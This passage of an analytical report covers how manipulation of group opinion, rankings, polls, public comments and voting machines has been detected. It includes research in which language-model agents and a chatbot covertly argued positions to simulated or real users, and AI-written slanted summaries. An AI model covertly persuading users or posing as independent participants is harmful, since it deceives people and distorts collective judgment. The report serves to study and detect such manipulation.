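He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, simulated a coordinated campaign. They had language models play 200 Reddit users with known histories of opinions, and these simulated users discussed a topic for 50 rounds. In a second version, they added 80 agents that always argued against the initial majority.

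The results varied widely by topic. The added agents raised the share of simulated humans on their side by 33.2 percentage points for capitalism, 21.5 for Brexit, 12.5 for abortion and 0.5 for feminism. He and colleagues suggest that opinion moves more easily where the existing consensus is weak. Their figures fit this explanation poorly, because without the added agents 89% of the simulated humans ended up in favour of capitalism and only 80% in favour of feminism.

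The researchers then varied the campaign on abortion. Five or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but 40 did. When 80 agents posted in every eighth round instead of every round, most of the effect disappeared. When they left after ten rounds, opinion soon returned towards its earlier state, but the shift lasted when they stayed for 30. In a smaller group of 50, a single agent raised the opposing share from 10.4% to 42.9% when everyone could see its posts. Exposure may therefore matter more than the number of agents, which would make a high place on the page especially valuable.

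These results all describe how language models respond to other language models. The simulated humans read whatever the software showed them and answered every time, whereas real users skim, get bored and leave. The simulation helps identify which features of a campaign might matter, but it cannot be used to measure how much a campaign would sway real people.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

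Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested these fears in a large field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

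The covert arguments shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more precise measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was small but probably real, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the topic in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to the platform to create more opportunities. Rarity doesn't explain the whole difference, because even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A passing remark in an answer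 about something else is probably less persuasive than a sustained argument. The chatbot spent a median of 54 words on basic income in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

Users partly noticed the covert persuasion. On five-point scales, people who used the covert chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias than people who used the ordinary chatbot rated theirs. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These averages do not give a detection rate, because they could come from one user in eight raising their rating by a full point or from many users feeling slightly uneasy. Participants knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material, so ordinary users might notice less.

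The simulation and the field experiment conflict less than their headline figures suggest. In the simulation, the agents made up 29% of participants and posted constantly, and most of the effect disappeared when they posted less often. The field experiment tested something closer to this less frequent posting. Because it used real people, it is much better evidence about human opinion, and its results make large shifts from occasional covert remarks look unlikely.

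### What private conversations leave out

Users talked to the chatbot one-on-one and knew it was a machine. They saw no scores and no group of apparently independent people agreeing with each other, so the experiment did not test the mechanism that most worries Schroeder and colleagues, the appearance of a majority.

Thousands of people may also read a single forum comment, whereas a private conversation has no audience. If an agent persuades a few early readers to vote, their votes can change the ranking and so influence people who never read the comment. An agent on r/changemyview does not have to wait for a chance to argue either, because the person who starts the thread has asked for counterarguments.

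Groups also have defences that a lone user lacks, because other people can rebut an agent's argument and one suspicious reader can warn the rest. The chatbot's users could not see one another's conversations, so none could have discovered that it argued for basic income with some people and against it with others. The net effect in a group could therefore be larger or smaller than 1 point. To measure it, researchers would need to add agents to some discussions at random, with participants' prior consent to possible deception, and compare the votes.

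An operator with a set of convincing accounts could make them vote as well as argue. Voting may often take less effort, given how far a single early upvote raised final scores in the live experiments. But persuasion has one advantage, which is that a site that later finds the accounts can delete their votes but has no grounds for deleting the votes of real people they persuaded.

### When AI writes the summary

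An AI system can also influence a group without posing as a member. A site might use one to summarise a long thread, or a public consultation might use one to draft a statement that most participants could accept. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI, openly designated as a mediator, helped groups find common ground. Participants in such a process know that AI is involved, but may not know whether somebody has instructed it to favour one side.

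Research on AI-written summaries has focused more on whether readers can tell who or what wrote them than on whether readers notice slant. *LLM or Human?* examined how people perceive research summaries written with or without a language model, and the earlier studies it reviews mostly found that readers could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. A reader could correctly identify a summary as AI-written without noticing that it misrepresented the discussion. None of the experiments with agents and chatbots described above directly tests whether people notice a slanted summary of their group's views.

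Contributors can check whether a summary includes their own point, but this check is better at catching omissions than false emphasis. Suppose 60 people in a discussion support a plan and 40 oppose it because of the cost. A summary might read "participants welcomed the plan, although some raised concerns about cost". All 40 opponents could find their objection in it, and nothing in it is false, but a reader could not tell that 40% of the group opposed the plan. Someone would have to count the comments to find that out.

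Readers who skipped the discussion are in a weaker position to notice a slanted summary, much like people who hear a single answer from a voice assistant. In the mock Alexa experiment, far fewer people suspected bias after one slanted answer than after six. A group usually gets one summary of each discussion, so its readers may seldom see enough slanted summaries to become suspicious. The comparison is loose, because the experiment's participants were learning about foreign candidates and had no discussion thread to check.

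Researchers could test this directly by having people read or join a discussion, then showing them either a fair summary or one that misrepresented the balance of opinion. The share of people who called the fair summary slanted would be the false alarm rate, which could be high because people on the losing side may well object to an accurate summary. It would also help to ask half the participants, before they see the summary, to estimate how many people held each view, so that they have something to check it against.

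If 30 of the 100 commenters in a discussion are undisclosed agents, even an accurate summary will overstate support for the agents' side. Readers can't detect this by comparing the summary with the thread, because the two will match.

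## How real cases of manipulated votes and rankings came to light

Researchers running an experiment know what they altered and can count how many people noticed. In a real case, someone has to suspect a change without knowing there was one, then find evidence that convinces other people. Often one group becomes suspicious and another finds the evidence. Viewers of a rigged talent show spotted the suspicious numbers, but only a police investigation could establish who was responsible for them.

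### Repeating gaps in a television vote

*Produce 101* was a yearly talent show on the South Korean music channel Mnet where viewers voted trainee singers into a new pop group. The fourth season, *Produce X 101*, ended on 19 July 2019, when Mnet announced the 11 winners live. The vote totals combined a week of online voting with more than 1.4 million text votes.

Viewers first became suspicious on the night of the Produce X 101 finale because some trainees' results were unexpected (The Korea Times, 2019). Surprise alone is weak evidence of manipulation, since every contest disappoints somebody. The published totals were more informative. *Police investigate Produce X 101 vote counting controversy* (Lee, 2019) described how exactly the same number of votes separated some of the finalists.

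A group of 272 viewers filed a legal complaint. According to Soompi's *'Produce X 101' Viewers File Lawsuit Against The Show*, they pointed out that the vote totals of all the top 20 contestants were multiples of 7,494.442. If every total is a multiple of the same number, so is every gap between totals, and the same gaps will recur. TBI Vision's *CJ ENM under fire in 'Produce X 101' voting scandal* reported one gap of 29,978 votes, which is four times 7,494.442, rounded to the nearest vote.

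Only about one whole number in 7,494 is a multiple of this kind after rounding. The viewers chose the number after seeing the totals, which makes any one match less surprising but cannot explain 20 matches.

The pattern shows that the published totals were not raw counts, but it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Staff would have produced the same regularity by accident if they had converted each contestant's votes into a percentage, rounded it to a fixed step and converted it back. The production team said it had made mistakes. It apologised for the controversy on 24 July, in a statement carried by Soompi's *'Produce X 101' Releases Official Explanation Regarding Controversy Over Vote Counts*, but maintained that the errors had not affected the ranking. When asked for the correct totals, the producers said the actual numbers were difficult to verify.

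Mnet then asked the police to investigate. In November, the police arrested the main producer, Ahn Joon-young, for manipulating votes to favour particular contestants. Han reports in *Vote Manipulation in 'Produce 1~4' Results in Highest Level Fine* that South Korea's broadcasting regulator later imposed its most severe sanction on all four seasons, including the first, in which staff had manipulated the fourth vote.

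The viewers detected the manipulation because staff had carelessly produced false totals that were implausible even without other evidence. If they had added a few random votes to each total, they would have left no such pattern.

Viewers also missed the earlier fraud for a long time. SBS Star's *Following 'Produce X 101', 'Produce 48' Accused of Allegedly Manipulating Vote Results* (2019) reported that *Produce 48*, the third season, came under public suspicion only on 30 August 2019, when the broadcaster KBS questioned its final vote percentages. By then, fans knew what kind of pattern to look for.

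### Tweets that vanished before anyone read them

In Turkey, people sold places on Twitter's list of trends, which showed the words and hashtags that were suddenly attracting many tweets. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019), by Elmas and colleagues, describes their method. Astroturfing means faking grassroots support, and the attacks were "ephemeral" because the evidence disappeared almost at once.

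An operator made a set of accounts tweet the chosen keyword in bulk, usually within a minute, along with random words and phrases from a Turkish lexicon. The accounts then deleted the tweets, often before the keyword had reached the trends list. Twitter's software had already counted the tweets, so the keyword could still become a trend. Anyone who clicked on it would find what real users had since written about it, but the tweets that had put it on the list were gone.

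Some people in Turkey had noticed the fake trends anyway. The Turkish press had reported on them, mainly by interviewing the sellers, who presented themselves as social media agencies. The sellers were easy to find with a web search, and some advertised their services through fake trends. One Twitter account, @BuKiminTTsi, existed only to report such trends.

Elmas and colleagues followed up on these reports by examining the deleted tweets behind the trends, and repeatedly found the same random-looking text. They also ran a honeypot, an account used as bait for the attackers, and watched it post and delete tweets of the same kind while promoting fake trends. This linked the pattern directly to the people creating the trends. They then searched Turkish trends from 2013 onwards to find the first attack, and trained a classifier to find the rest.

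The attacks had been going on since at least 2015. The researchers identified more than 19,000 fake trends and more than 108,000 accounts that had promoted them, including some that the attackers had taken over from real people. These are minimum figures, because the method finds only attacks that leave this signature. It would miss an operator who wrote sensible tweets and left them up.

*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), a follow-up study, identified more than 212,000 such bots and found that Twitter had removed them in large numbers six times since June 2018. The operators quickly replaced them with accounts created years earlier. Twitter could evidently recognise many of the bots, but removing them did not stop anyone from using other accounts to exploit the way Twitter counted deleted tweets.

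### Likes on news comments

South Korean web portals let readers like or dislike the comments under news articles, which affects which comments appear at the top. Kim Dong-won, a blogger known as Druking, used a program called King Crab to produce these reactions automatically. Cho writes in *The Druking Comment Manipulation Case... Investigation Triggered by Inter-Korean Unified Team Issue* that Kim and a group of associates did this to help Moon Jae-in and the Democratic Party before the 2017 presidential election.

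Asia Economy's *Supreme Court's Final Verdict on 'Whitelist' Kim Ki-chun* reports that, according to prosecutors, the group manipulated reactions to about 1.4 million comments between December 2016 and March 2018. That period covered the whole election campaign and most of the new president's first year.

The scheme came to light because people suspected that organised groups were manipulating comments about one political issue, the plans for a unified team with North Korea, and not because of the election. The investigation that followed uncovered manipulation going back more than a year.

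Proof came from the group's own encrypted files. According to Wikipedia's *2018 opinion rigging scandal in South Korea*, the special prosecutor's team guessed parts of the passphrases from terms the group was fond of, such as the name of a school of Chinese astrology. After the team opened some of the files, Kim's associates changed their position in the investigation.

The Supreme Court upheld a three-year prison sentence for Kim Dong-won, known as Druking, for offences that included comment manipulation and bribery, according to Kim's *'Comment Manipulation' by Druking Kim Dong-won Sentenced to 3 Years*. Bae's *'Druking Comment Manipulation' Kim Kyung-soo... Supreme Court Verdict on the 21st* reports that prosecutors also charged Kim Kyung-soo, the governor of South Gyeongsang Province, with conspiring to manipulate the comment rankings. Oh and Cho report in *'Moon Bokshim' Kim Kyung-soo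 sentenced to 2 years in prison confirmed* that the Supreme Court upheld his two-year sentence and that he lost the governorship as a result.

This case comes closest of those here to full attribution, with a named program, named operators and a judgment on a politician's part in it. That took seized files, a special prosecutor and about three years, resources that no forum moderator has.

### A site that stopped trusting its own votes

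Digg, founded in 2004, was one of the first large sites where users voted for links. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in 2025 with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, and they opened a new version to the public in January 2026. They had expected fake accounts. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* reports that they planned to combine several signs of authenticity, and might have required people to prove they owned a product before joining a community about it.

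Digg closed in March 2026, and its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed "an unprecedented bot problem". Staff had noticed the problem within hours of the launch, when they saw spammers posting that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. This made a link near the top of the site worth money to anyone seeking a higher place in Google's results. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but Mezzell wrote that these measures were not enough, and that a community site has lost its foundation when nobody can trust the votes.

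Digg's staff detected the attack almost immediately but could not repair the count. They could ban only the accounts they recognised as fake, and they had no way to know what share of the fake accounts those were. If Digg had banned 30,000 fake accounts and caught nine in ten, more than 3,000 would still have been voting. On a new site with few regular voters, that could be enough to decide what appears on the front page.

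The only evidence is the company's own statement. Digg has not published which rankings were wrong, how many votes were fake or how many genuine users it banned by mistake. Bots were probably not the only reason for the closure, because Slashdot noted that the site had also struggled to attract users, and a founder may find it easier to blame bots than a lack of interest. But two things suggest that the problem was real: few companies would choose to announce that their own votes were unreliable, and Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'* reports that Digg intended to rebuild the site completely.

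### Polls without respondents

People can invent an entire result instead of tampering with votes. In August 2026 an unknown organisation called Median Strategies published at least three invented polls, on the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, the governor's race in Nevada and the mayoral race in Los Angeles.

The Los Angeles poll appeared on 12 August and put the mayor, Karen Bass, almost 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman, a city councilwoman. ABC7's *Widely shared poll results for LA mayoral race were fake* (2026) reports that it was presented as a survey of 560 voters, interviewed between 30 July and 5 August, with a margin of error of 4.1%. That margin matches the usual formula, 98 divided by the square root of the sample size, which gives 4.1 percentage points for 560 people. Bass's campaign posted the result as a sign of momentum, and the California Post reported it.

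Kenneth Mejia, the city controller, criticised the poll as soon as it came out, calling it a "push poll", which is a campaign message disguised as a survey. He was right to distrust it, but it wasn't a push poll, since nobody had called any voters. He had also endorsed Raman, and people readily find fault with polls that show their own side losing.

Professional poll-watchers had better grounds for doubt. ABC News' *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026) reports that The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne, a website that collects polls, found basic information about Median Strategies missing, such as who ran the firm. Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne also wanted to know where the Wisconsin poll's voter list came from and which company had contacted part of the sample. Median Strategies did not reply, and both organisations left its polls out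 of their databases.

That protected their own averages but did not warn anyone who had seen the poll elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times kept asking questions, and on 17 August the firm admitted that it had made everything up, calling the exercise a "short-term social experiment". The false poll had circulated for five days. The people responsible declined interviews and have not given their names.

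One of the other polls, which gave Francesca Hong a lead of more than 20 points in Wisconsin, had already proved wrong when Hong lost. An election result can show that a poll was inaccurate, but it is weak evidence that the poll was dishonest, because genuine polls miss too. The result also comes too late to prevent any influence the poll had.

AAPOR (2026), the professional association of American pollsters, responded that invented polls can be hard to identify and advised journalists to ask about methods, especially when a result is unexpected. Median Strategies failed this check because it did not answer. Radcliffe conceded that the firm might have passed if it had given plausible answers.

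Another invented firm, Wedgewood Polls, was already doing so. It had appeared in June 2026, and it answered when FiftyPlusOne and The New York Times asked who was behind it, how it drew its samples and who paid for them. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) say in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* that they confirmed one of the two people named had worked in polling before. The New York Times cited about 15 of the firm's polls between June and October, according to Greene's *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (2026).

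The fraud became visible when Wedgewood sent FiftyPlusOne raw data on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Fake Poll Case Raises Questions About U.S. Poll Trackers* (2026), FiftyPlusOne found that all 511 respondents in a poll on the Mississippi Senate race had nine-digit identification numbers. It put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 10^-170.

Like the multiples of 7,494.442, this is an arithmetic trace, but its strength as evidence depends on an assumption about genuine numbers. A probability that small would result if each genuine number had a little under a one-in-two chance of having nine digits, independently of the rest (0.46^511 is about 10^-172). A survey company that gave every respondent a nine-digit number would produce the same pattern without any fraud, so the argument works only if we know what that company's real numbers look like.

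This case also ended with a confession. FiftyPlusOne asked Wedgewood for comment on 20 October, and the same day the firm announced that it had fabricated nearly all its data to show how little scrutiny pollsters face. It said that one poll, in Nebraska, was genuine. Greenwood (2026), in *'It's Misinformation'*, reports that the head of data science at another polling site had donated money to that poll to support young pollsters.

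The harm is hard to measure. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator who dropped out of a primary, said that donations "dried up" after a Wedgewood poll in late June showed her support falling below 10%. Nate Silver, who runs an election forecast, found that removing the firm's polls left his averages basically unchanged. Both can be right, because a false poll may barely move an average of many polls but still hurt a candidate when it is reported on its own. But McMorrow's campaign may have been losing support anyway, and there is no way to know how it would have gone without the poll.

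The fake Los Angeles poll circulated for five days before it was exposed, whereas Wedgewood kept publishing for about four months. The difference probably came largely from how much effort each firm made. That advantage may be getting easier to gain. In *A troubling trend of fake polls*, Morris (2026) argues that AI tools have made it trivial to fabricate a poll's paperwork and even its detailed tables. A forger could presumably also use them to vary the length of the identification numbers.

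### Twenty thousand emails to a regulator

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality around Los Angeles, considered rules to encourage people to replace gas heaters with electric ones. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while an agenda item usually attracts a handful of comments. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

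The agency's staff were the first to become suspicious, because the volume of emails was extraordinary and some looked wrong. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Takemura adds in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages seemed to be from different people but came from a single address. The address belonged to CiviClick, a company that organises mass emails for political campaigns.

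Staff then wrote to 172 of the supposed senders to ask whether the comments were theirs. Five replied. Two had sent their emails, and three knew nothing about them.

This was the most direct test available, because only the person named knows whether they wrote. But with five answers, the true share of senders who would deny writing could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%, even if those who replied were typical. They may not have been, because someone puzzled by the question might be more likely to reply than someone who had clicked a button months before, or might take it for spam and delete it. The agency said it could not draw a definite conclusion, which seems right, since it has good evidence that some of the comments were false but almost none about how many.

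The public learned of this through the Los Angeles Times, whose reporters requested and obtained the agency's records. Their story, which GovTech republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to a campaign run by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant. In a sponsored magazine article months earlier, Klink had openly credited CiviClick with making the difference.

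CiviClick advertises AI tools that personalise letters, but its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has denied using them in this campaign. He also said the company had contacted more than half a million people. If so, about one in 25 would have had to respond to produce 20,000 emails, which is possible. For the integrity of the consultation, whether the people named on the emails agreed to them matters more than whether AI wrote them. A resident who approves a letter drafted by AI has expressed a real opinion, but any letter is fake if the person named on it never agreed to it, even if it was written entirely by hand.

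It is also uncertain whether the emails decided the vote. People inside the agency told the reporters that the emails almost certainly influenced it. But about 250 people also took part in the board's meeting, many of them opposed, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that a ban or penalties on gas appliances would face a legal challenge.

A later public website, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, tries to reach the people whose names appeared by letting residents search the comments its makers have obtained. Its description of the data names a second firm that submitted comments in bulk. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reported that state lawmakers asked California's attorney general in March 2026 to look into the campaign. The agency has considered more thorough checks and a secure portal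 for comments.

A similar case had come to light by accident in North Carolina, after a CiviClick campaign for a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners wrote back to constituents who had apparently emailed them, and learned that those people had sent nothing. Politicians who receive thousands of emails seldom answer them individually, but they could easily check whether the messages are genuine by replying to a few dozen senders picked at random.

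### Who noticed first

| First to suspect | Case | How long it ran before the public knew | What they had | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | *Produce 101* | Parts of four yearly seasons | Repeating gaps between totals | Police investigation and regulator's findings |
| Users and journalists | Turkish trends | Not clear; attacks date from at least 2015 | Odd trends and sellers who gave interviews | Researchers' analysis of deleted tweets, and a bait account |
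| No single first detector | Druking | About 15 months | Suspicious comments about a unified Korean team | Decrypted files and court judgments |
| Platform staff | Digg | About two months | Spammers' own posts | Company statement only |
| Poll-watchers and a political opponent | Median Strategies | Five days for the Los Angeles poll | Missing information and unanswered questions | Confession |
| Poll-watchers | Wedgewood Polls | About four months | Identical length of respondent numbers | Confession |
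| Staff of the agency that received the comments | Air quality consultation | Several months | Unusual volume and errors in the emails | Not settled |

No case began with an insider at the manipulating organisation coming forward. Journalists were rarely the first to suspect anything, but they got Median Strategies to confess and made the air quality agency's doubts public.

The table contains only manipulation that somebody discovered and made public, and some kinds are more likely to be discovered than others, so it can't reliably rank the detectors. Suppose 100 operations are clumsy and 900 are careful, and people discover half of the clumsy ones but only 1% of the careful ones. The public would then know of 50 clumsy operations and nine careful ones, and would wrongly conclude that most are clumsy.

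The share of cases credited to each kind of detector is distorted too. Ordinary users can discover only manipulation that leaves a visible trace. Platforms catch many accounts without telling anyone. Reddit's bans of AI accounts on r/changemyview, for example, became known because the researchers who ran the accounts described the bans. Two of the seven cases in the table ended with confessions from people who said they were running an experiment and who may have intended to reveal it eventually. Someone who rigs a vote for money has reason to keep quiet. According to Morris, Research 2000, a polling firm accused of fraud in 2010, faked a daily poll on President Obama for more than a year before it was caught.

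These cases also leave out false suspicions. Fans of losing contestants must often have searched the totals for patterns and found none, or found meaningless ones, but nobody documented those searches. The cases therefore provide neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate.

Researchers could estimate how much manipulation goes undiscovered by using a method that biologists use to count animals. Two teams would search the same site independently. If one found 40 manipulated rankings and the other found 50, with 20 in common, the second team would have found half of the first team's cases. Presumably it would also have found about half of all cases, so the total would be about 100, including 30 that neither team found. The estimate would be too low if some kinds of manipulation left no trace that either team could find.

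## How many people must notice before an alarm is justified

Voters complain about voting machines in honest elections too, so a single complaint is weak evidence of tampering. Officials need to know whether they are receiving more complaints than an honest election would produce. That depends on how many people voted, how many votes someone changed, how often the affected voters report it, and how often other voters report a change that never happened.

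### True and false reports

The expected number of reports is:

n × f × d + n × (1 − f) × a

Here n is the number of voters and f is the share with altered votes. The detection rate d is the share of affected voters who notice the change and report it to an official. The false report rate a is the share of unaffected voters who report a change.

Suppose 100,000 people vote in a two-candidate race that should end 51,000 to 49,000, a margin of 2 points. Each switched vote takes one from the leader and gives one to the opponent, so malicious software can produce a tie by switching half the margin, or 1,000 votes. If 6.6% of the affected voters report it, as in the Michigan mock election, officials will receive about 66 true reports. The false report rate, *a*, is unknown, so every value used for it here is an assumption. If *a* is 0.1%, the 99,000 unaffected voters add 99 false reports, for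 a total of 165.

An honest election of the same size would produce about 100 reports. If voters report independently, the number would reach 120 by chance in only about 3% of honest elections. An alarm set at 120 would catch this attack almost every time.

That alarm works only if officials know the false report rate. If it could be as high as 0.2%, an honest election might produce 200 reports, so 165 would look normal. A larger electorate does not help, because the true reports always come from about 0.066% of voters, and uncertainty of that size about the false report rate is enough to hide them.

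| Voters | Votes switched | Reporting rate (d) | Assumed false report rate (a) | True reports | False reports | Reports in an honest election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 6.6% | 0.1% | 66 | 99 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 6.6% | 0.2% | 66 | 198 | 200 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 6.6% | 0.1% | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 99 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 80% | 0.1% | 40 | 5 | 5 |

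With 5,000 voters, officials could not rely on the number of reports even if they knew *a* exactly. They would expect about eight reports after an attack and five without one. An alarm set at ten reports would go off in about 3% of elections without an attack but catch only about 31% of attacks.

If 80% of affected voters reported the change, the attack would be obvious in both elections. The true numbers would be higher still, because voters who report an error can usually correct their ballots, and the attacker has to alter more ballots to make up for it. Bernhard and colleagues include this in their model. If the margin is m, written as a fraction, the share of all voters who report a problem after a successful attack is at least:

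m × d / (2 × (1 − d))

If 6.6% of affected voters reported the change, the attacker in the larger election would need to alter about 1,071 ballots instead of 1,000. At a reporting rate of 80%, that number would rise to 5,000, and 4,000 voters would report the change.

### Setting the threshold

The right threshold also depends on what officials will do when reports reach it. Bernhard and colleagues give the example of officials investigating if 0.1% of voters report a problem but rerunning an election only if 1% do. With a margin of half a point, an attack just large enough to change the winner would trigger an investigation only if more than 29% of affected voters reported it, and a rerun only if more than 80% did. If affected voters reported at the Michigan rate of 6.6%, fewer than one voter in 5,000 would report anything.

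Altered ballots are much easier to detect when few people use the machines. In Maryland, most voters mark paper ballots by hand and 1.8% use ballot-marking devices. An attacker using only those devices would have to alter about 15% of the ballots they print to overturn a half-point margin. If 6.7% of the voters whose ballots were altered reported it, 1% of all the devices' users would complain.

All these figures assume that the attacker picks voters at random, not those least likely to check their ballots.

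### How many false reports are normal?

In October 2026, during early voting for the US midterm elections, voters in five states complained that touchscreens had selected the wrong candidate. Election officials blamed user error or poorly calibrated screens and said complaints were no more common than in past years, according to AP's *Reported challenges with touchscreen voting machines don't signal election rigging* (2026). The story shows that false reports are routine, but it gives no count for 2026 or any earlier year, so readers can't use it to estimate how often they occur.

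Stella Parton, the singer Dolly Parton's sister, complained that she had to correct her vote three times. Tennessee officials concluded that she had most likely kept touching the wrong part of the screen (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Dolly Parton’s sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote*). Voters made similar complaints in Mississippi in 2019 and in Georgia and Illinois in 2024. *Dispelling Unfounded Claims About Voting Machine Issues* (Constan, 2026) found no evidence of deliberate switching.

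These voters saw the wrong name on the screen and could fix it before printing, unlike the Michigan voters, whose errors appeared only on paper. Officials could therefore reduce the false report rate by counting complaints about printed ballots separately. Some false reports would remain, because a voter can touch the wrong name and not notice until reading the printed ballot.

Publicity makes the count harder to interpret. Posts about the machines drew tens of thousands of likes, shares and views, which measure audience size, not the number of faults. A widely read post may lead some people to check their ballots more carefully and others to take their own mistakes for fraud, so d and a can rise together. Reports also stop being independent, so the number of reports in an honest election will exceed a fixed threshold more often than the simple calculation predicts.

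Officials can also be too quick to dismiss complaints. Staci Decker, who runs elections in Kendall County, Texas, told AP that "100% of the time" the cause of such complaints is a voter touching the wrong part of the box or tapping hard enough to upset the calibration. That may be true of every complaint the county has received, but an official who assumes it in advance would also dismiss reports caused by a real attack.

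Passive testing tracks how many printed ballots voters hand back as spoiled. That count includes ballots from people who changed their minds or made a mistake, so the normal rate of spoiled ballots is probably much higher than 0.1%. In *They may look and look, yet not see*, Stark and Xie calculate how many voters an election would need for passive testing to miss no more than 5% of attacks and raise false alarms in no more than 5% of honest elections.

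With a 2-point margin and a 7% reporting rate, a contest needs 115,150 voters before an alarm can be justified if people normally spoil 0.5% of ballots, and 336,160 if they normally spoil 1.5%. Raising the reporting rate to 25% reduces those numbers to 9,919 and 27,325. Halving the margin roughly quadruples them. The median US jurisdiction had 4,470 voters in 2020, too few in all of these cases.

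Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume officials know the normal spoilage rate exactly. Stark and Xie argue that the rate varies with the ballot, the place and the election, so past records are of little help in choosing a threshold.

### Why many reports may not settle the matter

Even if officials know the false report rate and are confident that 66 of their 165 reports are genuine, they cannot tell whether the attack changed the winner. The attacker needed to alter 1,000 ballots for a tie. The Michigan reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%, so 66 genuine reports could mean anywhere from about 470 to about 2,200 altered ballots.

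The reports may also be lies. In this example, 66 people who falsely claimed that a machine had changed their vote would add as many reports as 1,000 switched votes. Appel and colleagues describe a larger attack in which machines alter 5% of ballots, a tenth of voters check carefully, and half of the careful checkers with altered ballots notice the error. One voter in 400 then asks for a new ballot, and the remaining errors still move the margin by 9.5 points (Appel and colleagues give 9.75). No responsible official would cancel an election because one voter in 400 complained, since a small group could then cancel any election it expected to lose.

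An investigation may not resolve the doubt either. Examining a machine can reveal tampering, but finding no evidence does not rule it out, because skilled attackers may leave no digital trace. Audits that can correct a miscount cannot correct this kind of attack, since the wrong names are on the paper ballots and even a full recount would repeat the errors. Ballot secrecy also prevents officials from asking each voter to identify and fix their ballot.

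The only remedy may be a new election. Appel and colleagues point out that a new election is expensive, may delay the winner's taking office, and may attract different voters. The same problem could also recur if officials use the same machines.

But officials can act before they have proof. *No Simple Answers* (Adler, 2022) recommends that they monitor problems across a county or state in real time and have a plan to replace suspect machines with paper ballots. A handful of similar complaints about one machine would justify taking it out of service and examining it, because a false alarm does little harm. Cancelling a result needs much stronger evidence.

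### The dispute over testing the machines

Officials could instead test the machines directly, which would not depend on voters noticing anything. Tests before election day are easy to evade, because malicious software can check the date and print accurate ballots until voting begins. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (Wallach, 2019) proposes testing during the election. Auditors would visit polling places at unpredictable times, enter a prepared set of choices on a machine and compare the printed ballot with those choices. They would keep the test ballots out of the ballot box.

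A misprint found this way is much better evidence than a voter's complaint. The auditor's choices are not secret, so other people can watch the test and confirm what the auditor entered. Wallach argues that finding a single machine misprinting votes, anywhere in a county, would be enough reason to call the police.

If a machine alters a share p of its ballots at random, the chance of catching at least one altered ballot in t tests is:

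1 − (1 − p)^t

If an attack alters 1% of ballots, 300 tests give about a 95% chance of detecting it and 468 tests give 99%. The number of tests needed does not grow with the electorate, so the method is relatively cheap in large counties. In Harris County, Texas, where 1.2 million people voted in November 2018, Wallach estimates that two trained auditors at each of 52 early voting centres could run 500 tests with no more than about three a day.

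Stark and Xie reply that an attacker does not have to choose ballots at random. Malicious software could alter only the ballots of people who vote slowly, use the audio interface or choose a language other than English. Tests that do not imitate those voters would never trigger a misprint.

In response to earlier drafts of this argument, Wallach proposes that auditors build a statistical model of how people vote and draw their tests from it. Past ballots show which choices people combine, machine logs show how long they take, and usability experiments can provide some of the missing data. Political consultants already build detailed models of voters, and Wallach considers this a similar engineering problem.

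Stark and Xie calculate how much data such a model would require. Even with three contests of two candidates each and a short list of settings and habits, they count about 6.14 million ways to use a machine. To guarantee a 95% chance of catching an attack on 5% of ballots, auditors would first have to observe at least 1.08 million voters in detail. That is more than the turnout in 99.7% of US jurisdictions, and watching people vote so closely would break the law on ballot secrecy.

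Much of this disagreement is about the standard of proof. Stark and Xie want a guarantee against the worst case, an attacker who knows exactly how people vote and targets the habits that the auditors' model misses. Wallach wants tests that make an attack risky enough to deter most attackers, and notes that the attacker must commit to a plan first, while officials can change their tests until election day. A real attacker would probably know less than Stark and Xie assume, so live tests might catch many attacks even though they can't guarantee it. But if the tests found nothing, officials could not say how likely it was that they had missed an attack.

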